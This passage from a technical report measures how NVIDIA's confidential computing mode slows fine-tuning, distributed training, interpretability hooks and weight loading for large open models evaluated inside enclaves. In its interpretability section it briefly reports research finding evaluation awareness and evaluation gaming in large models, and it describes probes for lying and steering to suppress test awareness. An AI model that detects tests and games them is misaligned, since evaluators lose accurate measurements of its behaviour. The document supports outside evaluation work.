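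Verma and Drean explain that LoRA reduces the arithmetic in a training step but still needs much of the same coordination. CC mode slows that coordination, so the delay makes up a larger share of a LoRA step than of a full fine-tuning step.

A rough calculation supports this. If the forward pass is one unit of arithmetic, the backward pass is about two, one to carry the error back through the layers and one to compute a gradient for every weight. LoRA skips nearly all of the weight gradients because most weights are frozen, so its step takes about two units instead of three. On the B300s, full fine-tuning took 27% longer in CC mode, which corresponds to a delay of 0.8 units. The same delay would add 40% to a LoRA step, close to the measured 42%. On the H200s, the same calculation gives 33%, well below the measured 48%. The adapters could explain some of the difference, since each adds small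 multiplications that need their own launches. With only one run per mode, some of it could also be chance.

LoRA probably still finishes sooner than full fine-tuning in CC mode. By the same estimate, a full fine-tuning step on the B300s would take 3.8 units of time and a LoRA step 2.8. The overhead therefore gives a researcher who already planned to use LoRA no reason to switch to full fine-tuning. Processing more text in each step makes more sense, if there is enough memory, because the fixed delays then take up a smaller share of the total time.

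The figures are medians taken after a warm-up period, typically over 80 to 100 steps, so they barely reflect the time spent loading the model or saving weights. That time could matter in a short fine-tuning job.

### Training on eight B200s

Asad and Grunseid measured smaller losses on eight B200s. They used Megatron-core, NVIDIA's library for large training runs, to train two models of their own. One was a dense model, which uses all of its weights for every token, and the other was a mixture of experts:

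| Model | Number format | Step without CC mode | Step with CC mode | Time added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41B dense, tensor parallelism | bf16 | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41B dense, tensor parallelism | FP8 | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43B mixture of experts, expert parallelism | bf16, according to the paper's summary | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

Asad and Grunseid's headline figure for the training slowdown, 10 to 13%, leaves out the FP8 result. Their summary table labels the figure as bf16, but their deployment advice repeats it without the label.

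Bf16 stores each number in 16 bits and FP8 in 8. Blackwell GPUs can multiply FP8 numbers faster, which should shorten the step. Asad and Grunseid argue that encryption therefore has a greater effect with FP8, because communication, which FP8 doesn't speed up, takes a larger share of the step. But in their test, the FP8 step was 4% longer than the bf16 step even without CC mode, so this explanation doesn't fit their measurements.

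The FP8 runs used delayed scaling, in which the software chooses a scaling factor for each set of numbers based on the largest values in recent steps. Tracking these values usually requires extra small kernels and extra exchanges between GPUs, both of which CC mode slows. This could explain why FP8 lost more speed in CC mode, but it wasn't tested. The advice to use bf16 makes sense for this setup, where FP8 was slower than bf16 with CC mode on or off. It may not hold for a model that runs much faster in FP8 without CC mode.

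### Is encryption really the cause?

The encryption of large transfers between GPUs probably doesn't explain all of the training overhead, although Asad and Grunseid attribute the entire overhead to encrypted traffic between GPUs. In their link test on four B200s, an all-reduce took 19% longer in CC mode. At that rate, even a training step made up entirely of large all-reduces would take only 19% longer, less than the 24% they measured with FP8. To explain the 13% slowdown in the bf16 run, all-reduces would have to take up about 70% of the step. The links might behave differently with eight GPUs, however.

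Verma and Drean's results are consistent with this. Full fine-tuning on H200s lost 18% of its throughput, even though H200s don't encrypt NVLink traffic at all. The fixed delays for launches and for exchanges between GPUs, which also occur on Hopper GPUs like the H200, could explain this loss.

Communication could still be the main cause on the B200s. Asad and Grunseid found that the GPUs were busy for the same share of the time with CC mode on and off, but drew less power with it on. GPUs normally count as busy while they exchange data, so this fits longer waits for other GPUs better than waits for CPU commands. The cause matters because NVIDIA could shorten the fixed delays in later firmware, while Asad and Grunseid describe the training overhead as a hardware floor. Training a small model on one GPU and then on several, with and without CC mode, would help separate the causes.

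The two companies' results also differ in the size of the loss. Asad and Grunseid's bf16 runs lost 12% of throughput with the dense model and 10% with the mixture of experts, compared with 18 to 21% for Verma and Drean's full fine-tuning. The software may explain much of this difference. Verma and Drean ran AutoModel with Hugging Face's general-purpose Transformers library, which makes it easy to load many different models. The name of the settings file also suggests that their Llama runs used SQuAD, a collection of short reading-comprehension passages, and short texts can mean less arithmetic per launch. Verma and Drean's figures are therefore probably the better guide for researchers who fine-tune on a small set of questions and answers.

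### Forty times slower, in an emulation

In January 2025, an academic paper by Lee, Wang and colleagues, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, had reported far worse results. With encryption, training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2.

The study examined data-parallel training, in which each GPU has its own copy of the model and the GPUs combine their gradients with a ring all-reduce. Pieces of the gradients travel around the ring once to be added up and a second time to share the sums. With *n* GPUs, this takes 2(*n* − 1) rounds. In each round, a GPU encrypts one piece and decrypts another, so each GPU performs 4(*n* − 1) cryptographic operations in total.

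The software starts a new all-reduce whenever it has collected enough gradients, so that communication can overlap with the rest of the backward pass. GPT-2 XL needed 142 all-reduces per step, or 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 cryptographic operations on four GPUs. ResNet-50, a much smaller image-recognition model, needed five all-reduces and 60 operations, and took 3.29 times as long with encryption.

At the time, NVIDIA had not released a driver for several GPUs in one enclave, so Lee and colleagues emulated the encryption. They wrote CUDA programs that encrypted and authenticated the data on the same GPU processors that ran the training, so the two competed for processing time. They checked the emulation against CC mode on a single H100 and found that running times differed by 1.3% on average for the language models and by up to 16% for the image models. Because this check used only one GPU, it couldn't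 validate the emulated encryption of traffic between GPUs, which caused nearly all of the slowdown.

The choice of workload also made the slowdown larger. Limited memory restricted GPT-2 XL training to one example per GPU in each step, so each GPU did little arithmetic between exchanges of gradients for the whole model.

Changing a setting in PyTorch, the most common library for training models, to send gradients in fewer, larger batches reduced the slowdown. In a two-GPU test with GPT-2 XL, this cut the number of transfers from 145 to 9. Each transfer took 1.6 times as long to encrypt and authenticate, but the total time spent on encryption and authentication fell by 90%. With the new setting, training took 1.62 times as long as it did without encryption on two GPUs, and 3.03 times as long on four. Even larger batches slowed training again because checking the integrity of each one took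 too long.

Lee and colleagues also tried fully sharded data parallelism, which divides the model's weights among the GPUs and collects them when needed. On two GPUs, it took only 21% longer with encryption. They attribute this small slowdown to the smaller amount of data in each exchange. However, this method used only five exchanges per step, and their other tests showed that the number of exchanges strongly affects the slowdown.

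Real hardware is much faster because it doesn't encrypt in this way. Lee and colleagues knew that Hopper's Protected PCIe mode leaves NVLink traffic in plaintext, but they assumed an attacker who could tap the links. Blackwell encrypts the traffic but loses only a fraction of its bandwidth. At the speeds Asad and Grunseid measured on B200s, encryption would add about 6 milliseconds to exchanging the roughly 6 GB of gradients in a GPT-2 XL step. A fixed delay of 15 microseconds for each of the 142 all-reduces would add another 2 milliseconds. In the emulation, most models took 200 to 800 milliseconds per unencrypted step on two GPUs, so an extra 8 milliseconds would add a few per cent at most. Larger gradient batches would also help far less on this hardware, since they could save at most the 2 milliseconds of fixed delay.

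### From 70 billion parameters to trillions

Llama 3.3, the largest model in these tests, has 70 billion parameters. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion, or 40 times as many, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026).

Verma and Drean mention that Tinfoil and Workshop Labs measured the overhead of training in an enclave on Hopper GPUs, but the two companies haven't published the result. Workshop Labs was adapting a much larger model, Moonshot's Kimi K2-Thinking, which has about a trillion parameters. Tinfoil (2026) wrote in March that Workshop Labs was building a private fine-tuning service on Tinfoil's enclaves for customers with sensitive training data.

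For a model this large, poorly adapted software can slow training far more than encryption does. Workshop Labs team member addiefoote8 gave the training code's speed in a Hacker News comment that doesn't mention CC mode. The team found Hugging Face's software impractical for this model, so it added the model to PrimeRL, an existing training framework. Expert parallelism and other optimisations raised the speed from 125 to 6,660 tokens per second on one server with eight H200s. Training on ten million tokens would take 22 hours at the original speed and 25 minutes at the final speed, or 37 minutes if CC mode added the 48% that Verma and Drean measured for LoRA.

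The team probably trained adapters, since gradients for a trillion parameters would take up 2,000 GB at two bytes each, more than the combined memory of eight H200s. On ordinary hardware, Fireworks AI, which sells fine-tuning services, uses eight B300s to train LoRA adapters for Kimi K2.5, another trillion-parameter model, but 64 B200s for full training.

LoRA on a model of this size could therefore run in a single enclave, although it has the larger proportional overhead. Full fine-tuning on 64 B200s would need eight enclaves that exchange data over a network, where CC mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA. Even without confidential computing, full fine-tuning of K3 puts extraordinary stress on training, communication and storage systems, according to *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026).

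The overhead may shrink as dense models grow, because each step contains more arithmetic. Kimi K2 may benefit less from its size because it uses only 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, so it does about as much arithmetic per token as a dense model with 32 billion parameters. It also has to launch kernels for its experts and move tokens between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid's mixture-of-experts model lost only 10% of its throughput, but they had tuned that run and the model was less than a twentieth of Kimi K2's size.

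Neither company measured reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers, receives a score for each and learns from the scores. Evaluators may need it to measure how capable a model becomes at long tasks with further training. Generating the answers takes much of the time, so the overhead would depend on the serving software as well as the training code. The serving software also has to load the updated weights after each round of training. If it runs in a different enclave, those weights have to take the slow route through the CPUs.

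## What happens when interpretability tools hook into the model?

Interpretability tools can make a large model run several times slower even on an ordinary server, because they turn off one of the main shortcuts serving programs use. In the one published test inside an enclave, CC mode then added about a third to the running time.

Outside evaluators want these tools partly because some models can tell when someone is testing them. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal this awareness, so evaluators need white-box access to counter it. It mentions that alignment evaluations of Anthropic's Mythos Preview already included steering. Small models are a poor substitute for large ones in this work. The announcement of the interpretability library *vLLM-Lens* cites 2026 research that found evaluation awareness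 in the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 and evaluation gaming in the roughly 750-billion-parameter GLM-5, but didn't find the same behaviour in smaller models.

### How vllm-lens attaches its hooks

The UK AI Security Institute publishes vllm-lens as an open-source plugin for vLLM. It works on the residual stream, the list of numbers that a model keeps for each token and that every layer reads and adds to. Alan Cooney's documentation for *vLLM-Lens* describes what happens to a request:

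1. The researcher adds an instruction to an ordinary prompt, such as which layers to capture or which vector to add at a given layer. The plugin attaches hooks to the model's layers if they aren't there yet.
2. vLLM processes tokens from many requests together. Each hook looks up where one request ends and the next begins, and touches only the tokens of the request that asked for it.
3. To capture activations, the hook copies them to CPU memory and compresses them without loss. With tensor parallelism, only one GPU needs to do this, because all the GPUs hold the same residual stream after an all-reduce. Steering has to run on every GPU, since each one continues the calculation with the changed numbers.
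4. When the answer is complete, the plugin collects the activations and returns them with the text.

A researcher can steer one prompt, read activations from another, and run a third as an ordinary query, all in the same batch. Reading or steering anything outside the residual stream requires changing the plugin's source code.

In eager mode, the CPU launches the kernels for one layer, runs any Python hook attached to that layer, and moves on to the next. A replayed CUDA graph doesn't return control to the CPU between layers, so the hook captures nothing. vllm-lens avoids this by turning off CUDA graphs for the whole model, even if the researcher wants to hook only one layer.

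According to vLLM's debugging guide, that setting also turns off torch.compile, which optimises the model's code before it runs. This optimisation often merges several small kernels into one, so eager mode probably needs more launches as well as slower ones. vLLM has a separate setting that turns off only CUDA graphs, and a run with it would show how much each change contributes.

### GLM-5.1 on eight H200s

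Pour Demain tested vllm-lens on Tinfoil's platform with GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave of eight H200s. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that jobs with hooks attached took 33 to 38% longer in CC mode, and they give this comparison:

| Configuration | Without CC mode | With CC mode | Time added | Time added, GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard vLLM with CUDA graphs | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
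| Standard vLLM in eager mode | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | Not given |
| vllm-lens in eager mode | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

The times in seconds apparently come from a model other than GLM-5.1, which the paper doesn't name. They match the percentages in the fourth column, while McCann-Sayles and Verma label the figures in the last column as GLM's. GLM-5.1's result with hooks is therefore the 33.4% increase, a loss of a quarter of its throughput, and the 38% at the top of the range comes from the other model.

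For that other model, switching from standard vLLM to vllm-lens raised the running time from 0.445 to 1.567 seconds without any encryption. CC mode raised it further to 2.168 seconds. The switch to vllm-lens accounted for about 65% of the total increase. At the same ratios, a job that takes 10 hours in standard vLLM would take 35 hours with vllm-lens and 49 hours with vllm-lens in CC mode.

Using vllm-lens also makes the slowdown from CC mode larger. CC mode added 0.049 seconds when vLLM could use CUDA graphs, but 0.601 seconds with vllm-lens, about twelve times as much. Most of the encryption overhead in this test therefore occurs because the tool makes the CPU send so many separate commands. A tool that worked with CUDA graphs would remove most of both slowdowns.

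The hooks add very little overhead. Without CC mode, the run with vllm-lens was slightly faster than eager mode alone, which must be chance. With CC mode, it was 2.6% slower. But McCann-Sayles and Verma don't report how many layers the hooks captured, which could matter a great deal. At the speeds Yin and Wang measured for small copies, copying 60 layers separately for every generated token would take 2.4 milliseconds with CC mode and 1 millisecond without it.

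They also don't give the prompt lengths, the number of simultaneous requests or the number of runs. The load probably affects the result more than anything else, because a large batch spreads the launch delays over more tokens. In the *vLLM-Lens* developers' benchmark, with 1,000 prompts and a 30-billion-parameter model on one ordinary GPU, the tool was about 20% slower than standard vLLM, compared with the 3.5-fold slowdown in the table.

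Taking a third more time is tolerable for many evaluations. The same developers' test of three lie-detection probes on 371 examples with GLM-5 took 5 minutes and 43 seconds on ordinary H100 servers. A 38% overhead would add about two minutes. The overhead matters more for someone collecting activations from millions of texts, or waiting for a result before deciding what to try next.

The slowdown would probably be larger on newer GPUs. Launches take twice as long in CC mode on Hopper GPUs, so if they caused all of the 33% slowdown in eager mode, they took up about a third of the running time without CC mode. Verma and Drean found that launches took 3.5 times as long in CC mode on a B300, which would make the same job take about 83% longer. Asad and Grunseid measured a similar slowdown, 94%, in eager mode on a single B200 with a much smaller model. Each launch takes even longer in an eight-GPU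 Blackwell enclave, so the slowdown there could be greater.

### Can the hooks work without eager mode?

In June 2026, McCann-Sayles and Verma proposed as future work running only the hooked layers in eager mode and the rest of the model as CUDA graphs. Cooney's documentation for version 1.1.0 of vllm-lens still describes ordinary PyTorch hooks.

The fix could use an existing mechanism. *DeltaServe* (2026), which adds fine-tuning to serving programs, describes how vLLM and SGLang already split a model into pieces when they process prompts. They replay the pieces whose shape stays the same and run attention eagerly, because prompts vary in length. An extended vllm-lens would make additional splits around the layers the researcher wants to hook.

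How much this helps depends on how many layers the experiment hooks. With a hook on one layer out of 60, about one-sixtieth of the model would run in eager mode. For the model timed in the table, that would cut the running time in CC mode from about 2.1 seconds to a little over 0.5, if launches are spread evenly over the layers. The fix would save no time if all 60 layers had hooks.

Other developers have since gone further by recording the capture as part of the CUDA graph. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026) describes a system that monitors a model's activations while it serves users. After the weights load, the system replaces one part of the model with a version that first copies the activations to a fixed location in GPU memory. The copy is an ordinary GPU kernel, so vLLM records it in the graph and every replay repeats it. If the capture doesn't run, the system withholds the answer.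 An evaluator would want a similar check, since empty or outdated activations might otherwise be mistaken for a real result.

*vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a general-purpose IBM plugin that takes the same approach. By default, the plugin records both capture and steering in the CUDA graph, and the paper reports only a small delay in generating text. Researchers can still attach Python hooks, but these run only in eager mode.

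The most complete version is an academic system that compiles interpretability tools into the model before serving begins. In *OrigaMI*, Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) surveyed 20 published methods and found that each could be expressed as reading a value, changing it, or changing it under some condition. In one example, the system compares the activations at layer 12 with a known pattern and, if they match, adds a vector at layers 15 to 23 that makes the model refuse. The result of the comparison stays in GPU memory, so the CPU doesn't have to take part in the decision. This should suit an enclave particularly well, because a Python version that decided on the CPU would have to wait for a copy across the encrypted link in the middle of every step.

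Some interpretability methods need attention scores, which show how strongly each token draws on each earlier one. Hooks alone can't capture these scores because modern serving programs never write them to GPU memory. Blum and colleagues also modified the attention kernel to save the scores above a threshold as it computes them.

The data from a recorded capture still has to be copied out of the GPU. Yu, Xiong and colleagues' *DMI* (2026) collects activations in a reserved area of GPU memory, which the CPU empties in the background while the model continues. On ordinary machines, a server using DMI runs nearly as fast as one with no monitoring. But CC mode can make this kind of background copy blocking. Moving the copies to a separate thread, as in the patched SGLang, could keep them from blocking the scheduler, though the captured data would still compete with the serving program's own copies.

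Not all work needs CUDA graphs. The AI company Goodfire left out CUDA graph support when it extended SGLang to save activations. It only wanted to process prompts, not generate answers, and launches take up a smaller share of the time when the GPU processes a whole prompt at once (*Interpretability infra at frontier scale*). An extra 12 microseconds on each of a thousand launches would add 12 milliseconds, whether the prompt had 100 tokens or 10,000. Researchers who collect activations from long texts may therefore see much less than a 33% slowdown, even in eager mode.

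The recorded tools are less flexible than Python hooks, which is an important drawback for exploratory research. A Python hook can do almost anything with an activation, and the researcher can rewrite it between two prompts. A recorded operation has to run on the GPU with fixed memory addresses, and changing it means recording or compiling again. Ko and colleagues let users change the steering vector and its strength with each request, which covers many experiments, but a new kind of operation requires new code. A sensible approach would be to develop a method in Python on a small open model and record it only for the large confidential one.

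### An interface for outside evaluators

Even a fast hook gives an evaluator more information about the model than a developer would be comfortable sharing. Raw activations from vllm-lens immediately reveal the model's width, because each token's list has one number per dimension. Evaluators who receive enough activations could learn much more.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, proposes an Evaluation Instrumentation Interface to control this. The evaluator would use a standard set of operations to request analytical results without seeing the weights. The interface would run inside an enclave, and a separate system would check everything that leaves it to limit how much someone could reconstruct from repeated requests. The paper also describes three ways of dividing trust between the parties, in the hope that developers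 will accept at least one.

Pour Demain's whitepaper describes an architecture with the same main parts. McCann-Sayles and Verma list four operations that its harness would allow:

- **Activation capture** could supply a probe that scores, for example, how likely it is that the model is lying.
- **Representation steering** could suppress a model's awareness that someone is testing it.
- **Expert-routing analysis** records which experts a mixture-of-experts model picks for each token. An evaluator could check whether dangerous questions activate experts that harmless ones don't.
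- **Input gradients** could guide a search for prompts that bring out hidden behaviour.

An interface can reveal less if the analysis is completed inside the enclave. Ko and colleagues' plugin already has a component that can reduce the captured data to a single score per prompt. That suits an evaluator with a finished probe, but returning only scores would hinder someone who is still working out what to look for, because that work needs much richer data.

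### Is the hardware ready and only the software missing?

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* concludes that confidential computing is "production-ready", while the instrumentation has a concrete design but still has to be built and tested. The first claim is reasonable for ordinary serving on one machine. Tinfoil runs its commercial models in enclaves, and NVIDIA claims minimal overhead for production inference, based on tests of Qwen 3.5 with its adapted SGLang. GLM-5.1 also ran in an enclave with hooks attached, so a very large model and a white-box tool can work together there.

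"Production-ready" is too broad a label for confidential computing hardware, because its performance depends heavily on what people run on it. NVIDIA and others have optimised the software for production inference. Verma and Drean advise customers never to use eager mode in an enclave and call it the most expensive mistake they can make, but an evaluator using vllm-lens has to use it. The label also doesn't fit models that need more than one server, since *Double Blind Evals*, the technical report on the Gemini pilot, still describes large confidential clusters as a future milestone.

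The second half of the claim slightly understates what has been done. Pour Demain has demonstrated activation hooks in an enclave together with the access controls from its whitepaper. Both are parts of the proposed interface, and tools such as vLLM Hook could replace the slowest part. The limits on exported data most need testing, because the developer's security depends on them and speed benchmarks can't show whether they work.

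### What nobody has timed yet

Published measurements in CC mode cover only a small part of the four operations:

| Operation | Software that can do it outside an enclave | Published timing in CC mode |
|---|---|---|
| Activation capture in eager mode | vllm-lens | 33–38% more time on H200s |
| Activation capture in a CUDA graph | vLLM Hook, OrigaMI, DMI | None found |
| Steering | vllm-lens, vLLM Hook, OrigaMI | None found separately from capture |
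| Expert-routing analysis | OrigaMI | None found |
| Input gradients | Training frameworks | None found |

Steering in eager mode should add about as much overhead as capture, or slightly less, because it sends a vector to the GPU once and doesn't copy activations back. Expert-routing analysis moves little data, but vllm-lens can't do it without changes. OrigaMI can read and alter the numbers that decide which experts the model uses, so the code for this exists for some models.

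The slowdown for input gradients is harder to predict. Serving programs only run a model forwards, and *DeltaServe* lists the backward pass among the things they aren't designed to provide, so an evaluator would have to add a backward pass or load the model into a training framework. The arithmetic resembles that of LoRA, which also skips the gradients for frozen weights, so the 42 to 48% that CC mode added to Verma and Drean's LoRA runs is probably the best available guide. A search that tries one short prompt at a time would do less arithmetic per step than a training batch and could slow down more.

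*vLLM-Lens* ran two large models by dividing their layers between servers, using five servers with four H100s each for GLM-5 and four such servers for Kimi K2.5. No one seems to have published a hooked run across several enclaves, where each server would have to pass activations to the next through its CPU.

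## Do weights and activations fit in memory and on disk?

Eight H200s have enough memory to run a 744-billion-parameter model and do most white-box research on it if each parameter takes up one byte. Full fine-tuning doesn't fit, and neither do the activations of every layer for a million tokens. CC mode uses hardly any GPU memory, but it slows data transfer out of the GPU, which makes large collections of activations harder to save.

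### What fits beside 744 billion parameters

The technical report *GLM-5* (2026), by the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, gives the dimensions of a model of this size. The same dimensions apply to GLM-5.1, which has already run in an enclave with hooks attached. SemiAnalysis found that the two models' configuration files differ only in a software version number.

At one byte per parameter, the weights need 744 GB. Eight H200s have 141 GB each, or 1,128 GB in total, which leaves 384 GB for everything else. SemiAnalysis counts 754 billion parameters in the published files, so the remainder is about 10 GB smaller. At two bytes per parameter, the format of the original release, the weights would need 1,488 GB and wouldn't fit. McCann-Sayles and Verma don't state which version ran in their eight-H200 enclave, but it was almost certainly a smaller one, such as the one-byte version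 that Zhipu AI also publishes. Rounding the weights changes the activations slightly, so researchers should study the version that the developer deploys.

CC mode uses very little of this space. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's driver reserves 700 MB of a B200's 183 GB at startup, and that the amount doesn't grow with the workload. The same reserve on each of eight H200s would total 5.6 GB.

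The key-value cache, which holds the intermediate results a model keeps for every token, needs much more memory. GLM-5 compresses it to 576 numbers per token in each layer, compared with 2,048 in an older design that its developers also tested. At two bytes per number, the 78 layers take about 90 KB per token. An index that helps the model choose which earlier tokens to attend to brings the total to about 110 KB. All the attention heads in a layer read the same compressed numbers, so with tensor parallelism each GPU normally keeps a full copy of the cache. Each H200 has 48 GB left after the weights, enough for at most 436,000 tokens, or two texts of the model's maximum length of about 200,000 tokens.

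Phala (2026) tested the successor model, GLM-5.2, in an enclave of eight H200s, at one byte per parameter. With prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000, the slowest 1% of requests waited at least 8.6 seconds for their first token when the server had 32 requests at once, and 63 seconds when it had 64. Those 64 requests need cache space for 590,000 tokens, which is more than the GPUs can hold if GLM-5.2 has the same cache design as its predecessor. A full cache can't be the only cause of the delay, because the serving program ran at most 48 requests at once and made the rest wait. With 64 requests and prompts of only about 1,000 tokens, which need far less memory, the wait still reached 23 seconds.

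White-box work adds activations and gradients. GLM-5 represents each token as 6,144 numbers per layer, or about 12 KB at two bytes each. A backward pass needs the activations from the forward pass, but software can keep just this one list of numbers per layer and recompute the rest, which takes a little under 1 MB per token for all 78 layers. With that method, the main research jobs need roughly this much memory:

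| Job | Extra data in GPU memory | Size | Fits in 384 GB? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading one text of 200,000 tokens | A copy of the cache on each GPU | 176 GB | Yes |
| Capturing one layer for a million tokens | Activations | 12 GB | Yes |
| Capturing all 78 layers for a million tokens | Activations | 958 GB | No |
| Taking input gradients for a prompt of 1,000 tokens | One list of activations per layer | 1 GB | Yes |
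| Training a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 units on one layer | The autoencoder, its gradients and optimiser state | 26 GB | Yes |
| LoRA with 100,000 tokens per step and an adapter 1% of the model's size | The adapter, its gradients and optimiser state, and activations | 215 GB | Yes, with less to spare |
| Full fine-tuning | Gradients and optimiser state for every weight | Over 11,000 GB | No |

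The LoRA estimate assumes that the training software can use frozen weights at one byte each and divide the activations among the GPUs. Temporary buffers would take up some of the remaining space in every row.

Full fine-tuning needs so much memory because it stores several other numbers for every weight. A common setup with Adam, a widely used optimiser, takes 2 bytes for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for two running averages of past gradients. That makes 16 bytes per parameter, or 11,900 GB for GLM-5, which would fill at least eleven servers with eight H200s each. Muon, the optimiser that GLM-5's developers used, keeps one running average for most weights and would need about 8,900 GB. Some companies use less memory per parameter than the common Adam setup. Fireworks AI trains a trillion-parameter model on 64 B200s, which together have under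 12 bytes of memory per parameter.

Newer GPUs leave more room. Yin and Wang saw 267 GiB of memory on each B300, or about 2,290 GB on eight. That would hold GLM-5 at two bytes per parameter with about 800 GB to spare. But Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would fit only at less than one byte per parameter.

### Four megabytes for every token

Dense models with wide layers produce even more data per token. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 126 layers and represents each token as 16,384 numbers at each layer. At two bytes per number, one token produces 16,384 × 2 × 126 bytes of activations, or about 4.1 MB.

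Activations have to cross the encrypted link between GPU and CPU before a program can save them. At the speeds Asad and Grunseid measured, about 10 GB/s with CC mode and 52 GB/s without it, this sets the following limits for Llama:

| Captured | Size per token | Size for a billion tokens | Most tokens per second at 10 GB/s | Most tokens per second at 52 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 33 KB | 33 TB | 305,000 | 1.6 million |
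| All 126 layers | 4.1 MB | 4,100 TB | 2,400 | 12,600 |

These limits matter only if the GPUs can process tokens faster than the link can carry them. In Asad and Grunseid's bf16 training run, each B200 carried out about 550 trillion operations per second in CC mode. Reading a token takes about two operations per parameter, so eight B200s at that rate could read about 5,400 tokens per second with Llama. A link that carries 12,600 tokens per second wouldn't slow them down, but one that carries 2,400 would leave them idle more than half the time. For a single layer, the link is fast enough in either mode.

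*vLLM-Lens* makes this bottleneck worse than necessary. With tensor parallelism, it captures activations from only one GPU, so in an enclave they all go through one encrypted link while the other seven are almost unused. All eight GPUs hold identical copies of the activations, so each could send an eighth of the layers instead. If each link reached 10 GB/s with all eight in use, the limit for capturing all layers would rise to about 19,000 tokens per second, and the GPUs would again be slower than the links. Compression doesn't reduce the traffic on the link, because the tool compresses activations only after they reach CPU memory.

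Copying data in small pieces is also slower. Copying Llama's activations one token and one layer at a time would mean pieces of only 33 KB. Asad and Grunseid measured 1.86 GB/s for 64 KB pieces, and even that speed would lower the limit for all layers to about 450 tokens per second. Capture software therefore has to collect the activations of many tokens in GPU memory and send them together.

### From GPU memory to an encrypted disk

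CPU memory can hold captured activations only briefly. An eight-GPU server often has about 2 TB, which would fill up in 200 seconds at 10 GB/s. That is enough for about 480,000 tokens of Llama's full activations. When the host runs short of memory, it can move an ordinary virtual machine's memory to disk, but not a confidential one's, so the operator has to set aside all the memory the enclave might need.

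Saving data to disk takes it back out of the enclave, because the disk belongs to the host. CC mode doesn't encrypt files, so software in the virtual machine has to do it. The activations take this route:

1. The GPU encrypts them and writes them to its driver's bounce buffer.
2. The CPU decrypts them into the virtual machine's private memory.
3. Disk-encryption software encrypts them again with a different key.
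4. The operating system copies the result into its own bounce buffer, which the host can read.
5. The host writes it to the disk.

Reading the data back reverses all five steps. Network storage follows a similar route through the operating system's bounce buffer. Verma and Drean describe GPU traffic as passing through that buffer too, but Asad and Grunseid traced it and found only disk and network traffic there. So the GPU and the disk don't compete for the same buffer, but they do compete for CPU time and memory bandwidth.

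Linux reserves at most 1 GB by default for the operating system's buffer in a confidential virtual machine, and heavy disk traffic can use this up unless the operator enlarges the buffer. Encryption is less likely to be the bottleneck. Asad and Grunseid found that one CPU core can encrypt about 13.9 GB/s, and disk encryption can usually spread its work over many cores. No one seems to have published the speed of an encrypted disk in an enclave with GPUs, so researchers would have to measure it before planning a job that writes tens of terabytes.

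Anything left on the disk also needs a key that outlasts the session, since the keys protecting the CPU's memory and its link to the GPU disappear when the enclave shuts down. The key management service that releases the weights could hold this key too. Destroying it at the end of a project would make every copy of the activations unreadable, including backups the researchers don't know about. Ordinary disk encryption keeps the data secret but doesn't stop the host from replacing a block with an older version. For weights, the enclave can detect this by comparing the files with a known hash.

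### Loading weights and moving caches

Every new session has to bring the weights back from disk, and the choice of loading software can make this take seconds or minutes. Yin and Wang tried several ways of loading GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI whose files take up 59 GiB, onto a single GPU in CC mode:

| Loading method | B300 | RTX Pro 6000 |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM's default | 287.1 s | 287.4 s |
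| The same file format, with eight threads | 56.8 s | 66.8 s |
| fastsafetensors, a faster loader | 36.3 s | 36.8 s |
| With eight reusable connections to the GPU | 20.0 s | 20.5 s |
| With the connections opened in advance | 8.4 s | 8.8 s |

The default method took almost exactly as long on both GPUs, although the B300 is much faster, so the GPU wasn't the bottleneck. Extra connections help because CC mode makes copies within one connection wait for each other. But connections are slow to open and close. Opening eight took 5.2 seconds and closing them took 3.9, and a version that opened a new connection for each of the model's 15 files took 254 seconds. The fastest method opens the connections before loading begins and closes them in the background afterwards, so the 8.4 seconds don't include opening or closing them.

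Yin and Wang call the difference between 287 and 8.4 seconds a 34-fold slowdown, but both times come from CC mode. They don't give a time for the default loader without CC mode, so it isn't clear how much of the 287 seconds is due to encryption. The 8.4-second time comes from a single warm run, and a first load from an encrypted disk would probably take longer.

GLM-5 is about twelve times as large. At the default loader's average speed, its 744 GB would take 56 minutes to load through a single GPU, or 7 minutes if eight GPUs each loaded an eighth at that speed. At the fastest loader's speed, eight GPUs would take about 12 seconds, but the disk would have to deliver 61 GB/s. A disk that delivers 5 GB/s would take two and a half minutes to read the files, however fast the GPUs could load them. That delay is tolerable once a day, but less so for a researcher who has to restart the enclave after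 every code change.

The slow link also makes it a bad idea to keep part of the model in CPU memory, a common way to run a large model on too few GPUs. GLM-5 uses about 40 GB of weights for each token. If half of them had to come from the CPU, transferring them at 10 GB/s would take 2 seconds per token. Eight links would reduce this to a quarter of a second, which is still far too slow for most work.

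Moving the key-value cache to CPU memory is more useful. Researchers who ask many questions about the same long transcript can save its cache and reload it instead of processing the text again. For a 200,000-token transcript, GLM-5's cache is about 22 GB, which each GPU could fetch in 2.2 seconds at 10 GB/s, compared with 0.4 seconds on an unencrypted link.

Serving software tends to save more cache than it reuses. In one of Yin and Wang's tests on an RTX Pro 6000, vLLM sent gigabytes of cache to the CPU but later brought back only megabytes. When they changed vLLM to save a block only after seeing it at least twice, the amount sent fell from 2.3 GiB to 2.3 MB, and the wait for the first token fell from 1.6 to 0.5 seconds. This works well when a few texts recur often, but a text that appears only twice gains nothing, because vLLM doesn't save it until the second appearance.

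### How to store less

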